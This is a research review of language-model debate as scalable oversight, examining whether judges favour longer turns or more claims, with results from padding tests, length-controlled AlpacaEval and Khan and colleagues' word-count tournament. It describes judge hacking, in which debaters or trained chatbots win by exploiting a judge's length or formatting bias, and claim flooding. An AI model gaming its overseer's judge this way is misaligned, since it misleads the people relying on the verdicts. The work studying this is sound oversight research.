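# Verbosity and argument-count effects on judges in language-model debates

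## How does a language-model debate work, and where can length affect the verdict?

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. The judge is a person or a weaker model, and usually knows less than the debaters. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check on their own. Debate only helps if the judge favours the better case. If the judge leans towards whoever writes more or lists more points, a debater can win without being right, and training that rewards winning may teach it to do so.

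### Why researchers proposed debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, and for others, such as a robot's backflip, they can at least recognise a good attempt. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. They proposed having a second model look for the flaw and letting the first model reply, until the two had narrowed the dispute to something a person could settle. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving described debate as a variant of Christiano's earlier work on breaking hard questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly.

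The whole scheme rests on one empirical bet: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

The original debate design assumes that a long argument is usually long because it covers many sub-arguments, and that two strong opponents need only follow the one they most disagree about. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. They don't go through the beaches, the temperatures and the alternatives. A debate can therefore be far shorter than the full argument. If Alice lies about how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>n</sup>, Bob names the half of the range where her count is wrong, then the half of that half, and after about n steps the judge has a single number to check.

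Debaters gain little from being wordy in a debate like that. Later experiments use a looser format in which the debaters write paragraphs and the judge reads all of them.

### One debate, turn by turn

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only the debaters could read the story. This information asymmetry is a proxy for a future in which the debaters are smarter than the judge. The researchers assigned one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, whereas Irving and colleagues had let each debater choose its answer.

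One question asks who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a character called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. Debater A has the correct answer, which is that they went prospecting, found no radioactivity and had lunch. Debater B must argue that Eddie spent the hike teaching her about isotopes.

In round one, debaters A and B write simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other. A quotes Eddie's hopes of finding uranium and his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches. B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. To someone who hasn't read the story, B's case looks about as good as A's. In round two, each debater has read the other's opening. A points out that the isotope lesson comes from a dinner conversation after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking for it. B adds a quotation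 about chain reactions, which doesn't answer the point about timing, and calls the hike an educational journey. In round three, A repeats the timeline, and B now argues only that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge chooses A with 85% confidence, citing the dinner conversation.

In most of their runs, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to choose what the judge would read. The debater writes N versions of its turn (16 in the main experiments), and another model, which like the judge cannot see the story, rates how strongly each version would sway a judge against a placeholder opponent that merely asserts it is right. The top-rated version goes into the transcript. This method filters what the debater writes without changing the debater itself, although Quanta Magazine reported that these models had been trained to persuade.

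So length can affect the verdict before the judge reads anything. If the rating model scores long texts higher, the filter will pass them. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts outside the range of 70 to 150 words. When too few drafts fitted, they shortened the overlong ones. They also let debaters mark quotations for an automatic check against the story, so that the judge could tell real quotations from invented ones.

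### Consultancy and other versions

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to check whether a judge who does well after a debate would have done just as well by questioning one expert. In consultancy, one consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions but hears no opponent. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of current practice, in which developers train models on people's ratings of their answers and a model may learn only to sound right.

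Comparing debate with consultancy raises a length problem, since two speakers produce twice as much text as one. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's allowance from 750 to 1,500 characters a turn. Khan and colleagues gave the consultant 300 words a round and each debater 150, which caps either transcript at 900 words over three rounds. They first tried this arrangement to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate was winning.

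Judges were still more accurate in debate than in consultancy. With human debaters and judges, Michael and colleagues measured 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. With model debaters, Khan and colleagues measured 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy for model judges, and 88% and 78% for human judges. The amount of text therefore does not explain debate's advantage over consultancy, though it may still explain why one debater beats another.

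Some debates hide no text from the judge and rely instead on a gap in ability between debaters and judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of scientific and technological questions before non-expert people or less capable models, in three turns of up to 100 words per debater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model solve a mathematics problem and a critic argue that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times. If a fraction r of the votes backed the solver, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r, and the researchers trained on those rewards. They penalised overlong critiques but set no word limit on the solution.

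When the judge's votes are used as training rewards, debaters can learn to exploit any systematic error in the judge's decisions. Winning this way instead of by having the better case is usually called judge hacking.

### Winning more debates without changing the judge's accuracy

Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's side, whether or not that side is correct. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the two results. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, so measuring it requires an answer key, unlike measuring win rate.

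An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, turns many win rates into one score per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should beat the second with probability

$$\omega_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% expected chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated debater's chance to 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%. Only the difference between ratings affects these chances, so researchers fix one debater's rating at zero and rate the others against it.

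A debater's Elo rating can rise without any change in the judge's accuracy. Suppose two evenly matched debaters, X and Y, debate 100 questions twice, swapping sides, before a judge who is right 70% of the time. X wins 70 debates when arguing for the correct answer and 30 when arguing for the wrong one, for a win rate of 50%. X then learns a trick that wins it ten more debates on each side, which raises its win rate to 60% and its rating by about 70 Elo points. The judge is now right in 80 of the debates where X has the correct answer and 60 of those where Y does, so its accuracy is still 70%.

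The same thing happens when a model debates a copy of itself, which is how Khan and colleagues measured accuracy for debate. They also fitted separate ratings for a model arguing the correct answer, E<sup>C</sup>, and the incorrect one, E<sup>I</sup>. In a match between copies, the formula predicts an accuracy of

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}$$

A trick that adds 50 points to both sides' ratings doesn't change accuracy. In their experiments, the correct side gained more as debaters grew more persuasive, so accuracy rose, but they warn that a stronger debater prompt can leave average accuracy unchanged. A judge's preference for length lowers accuracy if it helps the incorrect side more than the correct side.

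Judge accuracy can also overstate how well a debate protocol works. Models trained to be honest tend to concede when told to defend a wrong answer. If a debater always conceded in that position, the judge would get a perfect score, but the protocol would be useless against a model that didn't concede. This is one reason Khan and colleagues tuned their debaters for Elo rating instead of judge accuracy.

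### Four things that "longer" can mean

"A longer argument" can mean one with more words per turn, more rounds, more distinct claims, or more claims per word. The invented arguments below all support the answer that a lighthouse keeper left his island because he was ill.

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Words per turn, with one claim in each version | "The doctor's letter orders the keeper ashore." (7 words) | "If we turn to the letter that the doctor writes, we find that it quite plainly orders the keeper to go ashore." (22 words) |
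| Number of rounds, with the same two claims | "The doctor's letter orders the keeper ashore. He coughs at every meal in winter." (both in round one) | The sentence about the letter in round one; the sentence about the cough in round two, after the opponent has replied |
| Number of distinct claims, with seven words for each | "The doctor's letter orders the keeper ashore." (1 claim) | "The doctor's letter orders the keeper ashore. He coughs at every meal in winter. His replacement arrives carrying medicine for him." (3 claims) |
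| Claims per word, with 22 words in each version | The padded sentence about the letter, from the first row (1 claim) | "The doctor's letter orders the keeper ashore. He coughs throughout chapter two. His replacement brings medicine. His wife mentions a high fever." (4 claims) |

The number of claims in a turn equals the number of words multiplied by the claims per word, so changing one of the three always changes at least one other. An experimenter who asks for more words gets more claims or more padding, and usually some of both. Asking for more content can also make a turn longer. When Khan and colleagues let a critic model suggest five improvements to a draft, the debater tried to include them all and stopped respecting its word limit, so they limited the critic to two suggestions.

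A word limit caps the length of each turn and, if the number of rounds is fixed, of the whole debate, but a debater can still make more claims than the opponent has room to refute. At seven words per claim, a 150-word turn can hold 21 claims. An opponent who needs 30 words to refute each claim can answer only five in a turn of the same length.

### Length effects and verbosity bias

A length effect is any change in verdicts that goes with the length of a text, whatever the cause. One possible cause is verbosity bias, a preference for the longer of two equally good texts. The difference matters because judges often have sound reasons to prefer the longer case, which may quote more of the story or answer an objection that the shorter one ignores.

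A longer debate can legitimately affect the verdict by showing the judge more of the story. Michael and colleagues worried that if a debate went on indefinitely, the debaters could reveal the entire story and the judge would no longer need to trust anyone. Under their limits, one round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story. They deducted a small penalty from the judge's score for every extra round to measure what debate achieves when the judge's time is short.

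Early on, Khan and colleagues found that debaters who revised their drafts after criticism won more often, but their arguments had also become much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the judge was rewarding better arguments or longer ones. They then held a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with length. They took this as verbosity bias, but a 300-word turn also has more room for evidence, so the ratings alone can't show whether the judge favoured length itself.

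How debaters use the extra space probably matters a lot. In another of their tests, model judges were most accurate when debaters could offer only quotations from the story and least accurate when debaters could offer only their own prose.

### Claim flooding

Claim flooding, better known as the Gish gallop, means making more claims than the opponent can answer or the judge can check, with little regard for their quality. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named it in the 1990s after the creationist Duane Gish, who made more assertions in his debates than an opponent had time to rebut.

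Irving and colleagues proposed a rule for AI debate that would make giving many weak arguments less effective. Competitive debaters lose marks for every opposing argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues argued that in AI debate, exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments should be enough to win, however many the opponent gave. Under their rule, each weak argument a debater adds would give the opponent another way to win.

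They saw two difficulties with the rule. Judges may find it unnatural and go on believing an emotionally convincing claim after a weaker one beside it has been refuted. Some good cases also consist of many weak pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. For those cases, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

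## How much do model judges favour longer answers of equal quality?

Most of the evidence on model judges and length comes from outside debate. Developers use language models to compare chatbots' answers because paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive, and a judge that prefers long answers will rank wordy chatbots too high. These comparisons have no opponent to point out padding, so a judge that favours padded answers there might not favour them in a debate. But debate researchers use the same kinds of model as judges, and Khan and colleagues listed a preference for longer arguments, even less persuasive ones, as one of four biases in theirs.

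Some model judges clearly prefer a padded answer to the original, while others show no reliable preference. Changing a judge's instructions can move it from one group to the other.

### How researchers separate length from quality

The most direct way to measure length bias is to pad an answer with text that adds nothing useful, then ask the judge to compare it with the original. An unbiased judge should call a tie or prefer the original. However, a model told to elaborate may add a helpful example or a new mistake, so that the two answers are no longer equally good. Mathematics problems partly avoid this problem, because a longer explanation doesn't change whether the final answer is right.

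Researchers can measure length bias without padding answers themselves by taking pairs that human raters called ties and counting how often the model judge picks the longer answer. The result shows the judge's bias only relative to the raters' own. If the raters favour long answers, the longer answer in a tied pair will tend to be slightly worse, and a judge with the same preference will look unbiased. Some model judges also call far fewer ties than people do. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with human verdicts on chatbots' answers. People had called 97 of the pairs ties. Claude Sonnet 4 called 98 ties, but Gemini 2.5 Pro called only 12 and GPT-4o only 14. A judge that almost never declares a tie has to choose between similar answers on some basis, which could easily be length.

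Unlike padding, truncation shortens a complete answer, so the longer version is better and the judge should pick it. Passing this test is weak evidence about bias on its own, because a judge that always favours longer answers would also pass. The test is useful for checking whether a judge that resists padding might just favour short answers, in which case it would pick the truncated version too.

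Statistical adjustment uses many verdicts on real, unaltered answers, so researchers don't have to create artificial pairs. They estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts and subtract that part. However, they can't easily separate the effect of length from the effect of things that usually come with it, such as detail.

### The first tests

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested a crude form of padding. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. A list of five items became a list of ten with no new information. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer better.

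Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). The judges easily recognised a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures did not come from an inability to call ties.

GPT-4's good result comes from a test that used only padding a careful reader would notice at once. In the same year, Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of comparable quality, according to the literature review in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). Apparently, a judge can recognise a reworded list as repetition and still tend to prefer a longer answer when the extra text looks like explanation.

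### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. For each one, a judge model compares a chatbot's answer with a reference answer. The chatbot's win rate is the share of instructions for which the judge prefers the chatbot's answer. In the standard version, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 wrote the reference answers and also judges the comparisons.

To take length out of that win rate, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an instruction x, it predicts

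$$P(\text{judge prefers the chatbot}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The regression adds up three terms:

- The model term, θ, is how much better or worse than the reference the judge finds this chatbot in general.
- The length term depends on Δ, the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the reference. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of those differences, puts chatbots on a common scale, and φ is how strongly length moves the verdict. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the effect levels off once one answer is much longer than the other.
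- In the instruction term, γ<sub>x</sub> is how difficult the instruction is, and ψ is how much more (or less) that difficulty affects this chatbot than the reference model.

Suppose φ is 0.8 and a chatbot is exactly as good as the reference, so θ is zero. If the chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the predicted win rate, ignoring the instruction term, is 65%. At three standard deviations it is still only 69%. Setting the length term to zero brings the prediction back to 50%.

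The length-controlled win rate is the average of this last calculation over all instructions. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the chatbot if its answers were as long as the reference answers. The estimate comes from the regression rather than from new judgments of shortened answers, so its accuracy depends on the regression.

Dubois and colleagues checked the adjusted ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena to 0.98, higher than that of any other benchmark they knew of. Proprietary models, which often write shorter answers, mostly moved up. Open-source models trained on human preferences fell the most, and Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers. Removing the length term brought the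 ranking closer to people's votes, so GPT-4 probably favoured longer answers more than the voters did.

The size of the length effect is easiest to see when one model writes all the answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions in five length ranges. A model judge compared each set of answers with the usual reference answers, which average 364 words.

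| Words requested | Average words written | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 21% | 44% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47% | 47% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 63% | 51% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71% | 54% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67% | 36% |

The same model's win rate rises from 21% with 146-word answers to 71% with 708-word answers. Adjusting for length shrinks that gap of 50 percentage points to about 10. The adjustment gives an odd result at 913 words. The judge still preferred these answers to the reference two times in three, but the regression attributes so many of those wins to length that the adjusted win rate falls to 36%. The unadjusted win rate is also slightly lower than at 708 words, and Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

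### Is the judge rewarding length or information?

A 700-word answer usually tells the reader more than a 150-word one, and Hu and colleagues built their objection to length adjustment on this point. They proposed that the quality a judge sees in an answer is roughly a sum of two parts:

$$Q \propto D + H$$

Desirability, D, is the chance that the judge accepts the answer for reasons unrelated to length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass, H, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer's content can't be predicted from the instruction alone. On this account, length affects the verdict mainly because longer answers carry more information.

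They tested the two parts separately. To vary desirability, they had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in different ways while keeping the measured information as constant as they could. Biased, illogical, self-contradictory and offensive answers all did much worse than ordinary ones, and answers written to be logical did better.

Two of these versions directly concern length. In one, the researchers repeated the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. The judge preferred the single copy more often. In the other, they told GPT-4 to write long answers full of broad, unrelated detail, and these also lost heavily. So this judge did not favour answers merely for being long.

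One experiment varied the amount of information in answers by asking GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed, with no other instructions about quality. Against the reference, concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones won 66%, while ordinary GPT-4 answers had a win rate of 50% by construction.

Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people who work in technology or research, all with experience of language models, to compare the same answers. They preferred the concise answers to the reference 11% of the time and the detailed answers 62%. These figures are close to the judge's raw win rates and much further from its length-controlled win rates of 35% and 54%. Hu and colleagues concluded that subtracting the effect of length afterwards is unreliable, because it also removes credit that readers think the answer deserves.

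This finding and the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Dubois and colleagues ranked different chatbots, some of which had probably become wordier in training without becoming more informative. Hu and colleagues compared answers from a single model prompted for more or less detail, so most of the extra length added information. A regression based only on word count treats length that adds information the same as length that doesn't.

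Hu and colleagues instead matched lengths in advance, by preparing reference answers in each of the five length ranges and comparing every answer with a reference of similar length. The detailed answers then won 55% of the time rather than 66%, and the judge agreed with the human raters to within about a point. They also re-examined TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training had made the answers longer as well as better liked. With matched lengths, the improvement in win rate fell from 8.3 to 7.0 points for the largest model and from 4.7 to 3.2 for the smallest, so about a sixth to a third of the apparent gain came with the extra length.

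The objection is strong, because a correction based on word count would penalise a debater for adding useful evidence. But conditional entropy is a seriously limited measure of what the judge ought to reward, since it rises whenever an answer says something new, whether or not it is true. A debater who adds five invented claims also adds information mass. Under the theory, only the desirability score can penalise those claims for being false. Desirability is defined by what the judge accepts, so a judge who can't check the claims would score them highly on both desirability and information mass.

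Agreement with the human raters doesn't settle the matter either, since people may have a preference for length of their own.

### Which judges still prefer padding?

Soumik's comparison of judges, published in April 2026, is the most direct test of how padding affects fairly recent models. It covered five judges: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so the results apply to models of that period.

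For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers and then expanded each one without adding new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Ties count towards neither share. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer, −1 means it always chose the shorter, and 0 means it had no preference overall. With no ties, a judge that chose the longer answer in 35 pairs and the shorter in 15 would score +0.40.

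For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. The table gives the padding scores under three prompts and the share of truncation pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer under the plain prompt.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, reasoning plus scoring criteria | Chose the complete answer |
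|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often. Both still picked the complete answer in nearly every truncation pair, so they were not just favouring brevity.

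With 50 pairs, chance alone can move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's −0.12 (a margin of six pairs) and GPT-4o's −0.04 (a margin of two) are not good evidence of any preference. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far from zero.

The expansion also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, producing an answer shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by which answer was longer, but the longer answer in them is the original, with no filler added, so a judge may prefer it for its quality rather than its length.

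The effect of the prompt is more worrying for debate. Asking the judge to reason step by step raised the padding score of four of the five judges and lowered none. GPT-4o went from neutral to a clear preference for the longer answer. With the prompt that combined reasoning and scoring criteria, all five scores were positive. Its criteria included completeness, and a longer answer can easily look more complete. Soumik found no prompt or procedure that reduced the preference for length in every judge.

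In the same experiment, the bias toward formatting was larger than the bias toward length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. Long chatbot answers often have more formatting than short ones, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

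Reward models, which score answers numerically for use in training, show a similar spread. Hu and colleagues used ten of them to score concise, ordinary and detailed GPT-4 answers, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) instead used mathematics problems, where extra explanation can't make a wrong solution right. A model rewrote solutions to be at least two or three times longer without changing the answer, and five reward models were tested on picking the correct solution over an incorrect one.

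The reward model DeBERTa chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was long and 50% of the time when it was concise, as a preference for longer answers would produce. The other four models were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81% with a concise correct solution to 56% with a long one, and the other three fell by between 7 and 14 points. A debater who padded a correct case would hurt its chances if one of those four models were the judge.

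### What do tests of newer judges measure?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. On 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical problem over the past two generations of models, but warned against assuming the same for other prompts or tasks.

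That conclusion looks too optimistic. The 21 judges include all five of Soumik's. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for padded answers, has a correlation of 0.001 in this test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.003. A judge can evidently have a correlation near zero here and still favour padding when the two answers have the same content.

The near-zero values are also hard to reconcile with earlier work on the same benchmark. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that answer length was strongly correlated with win rate on MT-Bench for both GPT-4 and human raters. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the human verdict on 79% to 85% of pairs that people had not called ties. If people tend to prefer the longer answers in this set, a judge that usually agrees with them should show some correlation with length even if it has no bias toward length.

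The test doesn't hold quality equal, so it can't show how the newer models would treat a padded answer. A padding test like Soumik's, run on judges from 2026 with reasoning switched on, would be much more informative.

### Do panels of judges reduce the preference?

One proposed remedy for a biased judge is to have several models discuss the verdict. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *Judging with Many Minds*. In one arrangement, which they call multi-agent debate, a judge compares two answers, a critic attacks its verdict, and the judge then keeps or revises it, for up to three rounds. Unlike in the other debates in this report, the models arguing are the ones giving the verdict, and the critic's instructions encourage it to disagree with whatever the judge said.

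One study lengthened one answer in each pair, using a method that earlier human checks had found to add little quality, and measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Judges working alone kept their verdict in about 72% to 79% of pairs. After one round with a critic, that share fell by 3.5 to 13 percentage points for every combination of models. The largest drop, from 74% to 61%, occurred with a version of Qwen 32B as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as the critic. Further rounds made no significant difference.

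A different arrangement did much less harm. Several judges gave independent verdicts, and a final model, the meta-judge, either chose one or wrote its own. The share of unchanged verdicts was only about one point lower on average than with a single judge. When the meta-judge wrote its own verdict, the share did not fall significantly.

Ma and colleagues interpret the result for judge and critic as an amplified verbosity bias, but their measure counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the longer answer. They ran the same kind of test for three other biases, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and to being told what most people prefer. Verdicts became less stable after the first round in all three tests. This could also happen if a critic who is told to disagree simply makes the judge less consistent. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know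 how often the verdict changes when the judge and critic discuss the same unpadded pair twice.

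## Do longer turns win more debates?

Longer turns won more debates in a tournament that Khan and colleagues ran to test the question. A model judge gave higher ratings to debaters told to write 200 or 300 words a turn than to those told to write 100. The reason is harder to establish, because a longer turn in this kind of debate usually contains more evidence as well as more words. Studies in which models judge debates between people offer little help, because they mostly measure something else.

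### The tournament by word count

The tournament had six players, three copies of Claude 2.1 and three of GPT-4-Turbo. One copy of each model aimed for 100 words, one for 200 and one for 300. They debated 291 questions about science-fiction stories. The judge was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the stories.

Khan and colleagues use a Swiss-style tournament, in which each round pairs players with similar records who haven't met yet. Under their rule for the number of rounds, six players need three, so only nine of the 15 possible pairings take place. In each match, the two players debate every question twice, once on each side, for a total of 582 debates per match. The judge also reads every transcript a second time with the labels A and B swapped, because GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when only the labels changed, and could be more than 98% confident both times.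 The researchers then fit the Elo ratings whose predicted win rates are closest to the observed ones.

Ratings rose with the number of words requested. Khan and colleagues call the rise notable but don't quantify it in the text. Under the Elo formula, a 50-point lead would give the debater with longer turns a 57% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead would give it a 64% chance.

If tripling the word count were worth 100 Elo points, it would help a debater more than switching from Claude 2.1 to GPT-4-Turbo or choosing the best of four drafts did in their main tournament, which had the same judge but strict word limits. With one draft each, GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 in 58% of debates, a lead of about 57 points. When Claude 2.1 could submit the best of four drafts, it beat a single-draft copy of itself in 60% of debates, a lead of about 70 points.

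The players didn't always write turns of the length the researchers requested. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to its target, but Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot by 70 words, so a turn from its 100-word player could be nearly as long as one from its 200-word player. The measured effect of requested length is therefore probably smaller than the effect of actual length.

The size of the effect may also depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same transcripts from the main tournament. In one match, a strong debater won 83% of the time against a weak one with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 76% with Claude 2.1 and 71% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weaker judges distinguished less sharply between good and bad debaters. They might also respond to length more or less than GPT-4-Turbo does, but a tournament with only one judge can't show which.

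### More words or more evidence?

Khan and colleagues attribute the result to verbosity bias, but it is at least as plausible that longer turns win because they have room for more quotations. According to a rule of thumb in their published debater prompt, a short paragraph and one quotation take about 100 words. At that rate, a debater with 300 words per turn can present nine quotations over three rounds, while an opponent with 100 words per turn can present three.

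The prompt also encourages debaters to use the space this way. It says that verified quotations are crucial, that new arguments earn points, and that debaters should always introduce new quotations instead of repeating old ones. The judge's prompt says to decide based on the evidence presented and doesn't mention length. A judge that follows those instructions should often side with the debater who presents three times as much verified evidence, and that wouldn't be a bias.

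Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. Among debaters built on the same model, the stronger ones used more and longer verified quotations. All of them had the same word limit, so evidence seems to have helped even when turns were similar in length.

A debater with 300 words can also answer each of its opponent's points and still add some of its own, while a debater with 100 words has to choose between the two. A judge may reasonably penalize a debater for leaving a point unanswered. That part of the advantage comes from the unequal word limits and would disappear if both debaters had 300 words, even if the judge's taste stayed the same.

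Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a condition that pads 100-word turns to 300 words without new quotations or claims, much like the padding tests of chatbot answers. They could also compare ratings for the correct and incorrect sides at each word count. The stories generally support the correct answer better, so extra room for evidence should help the correct side more, while a preference for length alone should help both sides about equally. Khan and colleagues calculated ratings by side for their main tournament but report only combined ratings for the word-count tournament.

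Verbosity bias very likely played some part. The AlpacaEval benchmark's judge is a GPT-4 model from the same period, and correcting its verdicts for length brought them closer to people's votes. But the tournament alone shows only a length effect, and an unknown share of that effect comes from the judge responding sensibly to a fuller case.

### Were the shorter arguments more truthful?

According to Khan and colleagues, the judge preferred lengthier arguments to "shorter, more truthful responses". The tournament doesn't support the claim that the shorter responses were more truthful. Every player argued for the correct answer in half its debates and for the wrong answer in the other half, so the 100-word players were on the true side no more often than the 300-word players.

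Debaters could still argue more truthfully in shorter turns. A debater with 300 words to fill might stretch a quotation or invent one. The researchers could check part of this because their software compares every quotation with the story, but they report only the ratings and the spread of lengths alongside the claim.

They also write that judges favour longer arguments even when these are less persuasive. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own definition of a persuasive argument as one that wins the judge's approval. They presumably mean that a careful human reader would find the longer argument less persuasive. In their advice to other researchers, they describe this as a qualitative finding that longer arguments could get credit for skill they didn't have. They read many transcripts while developing the protocol, so their impression deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how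 often a worse long argument beat a better short one.

### What happened once turns had similar lengths?

The researchers ran the tournament because they no longer trusted some of their own progress. In critique-and-refinement, a critic model that has read the story comments on a debater's draft, another model picks the most helpful comment, and the debater rewrites the draft. The rewritten arguments were longer, and the researchers couldn't interpret their early wins. They had the same doubt about any new prompt that happened to make turns longer.

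The researchers based the 100-word target and the limits of 70 and 150 words on the spread of lengths they had observed. A debater wrote three drafts for every one it needed, so a best-of-16 debater started with 48. If the researchers had to shorten an overlong draft, they marked where they cut it. The prompt repeated the limit just before the debater wrote its turn. It also banned closing summaries, which the researchers considered a waste of words.

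The filter made comparisons between debating methods fairer. The table shows the share of debates that the first debater won, according to three judges who read the same transcripts. A plain debater submits its first draft.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo with a critic against plain GPT-4-Turbo | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
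| Claude 2.1 with a critic against plain Claude 2.1 | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude 2.1, best of four drafts, against plain Claude 2.1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of four drafts, against GPT-4-Turbo with a critic | 56.6% | 55.7% | 53.0% |

With 582 debates in a match, chance can move a win rate by about four points in either direction, so with the main judge, a critic gave GPT-4-Turbo no detectable gain once the turns had similar lengths. We would expect this if much of the early gain had come from length, but it isn't proof, because Khan and colleagues don't give the early win rates and they changed the method in the meantime. Debaters with critics also conceded more often, since a critic could make demands that a debater with the wrong answer couldn't meet, and those concessions would have lowered their win rate.

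Even after the filter, debaters with critics tended to write more words than the others, yet GPT-4-Turbo as judge preferred the best-of-four debater in 57% of its debates against them. Between 70 and 150 words, choosing a good draft apparently mattered more than writing a few extra words.

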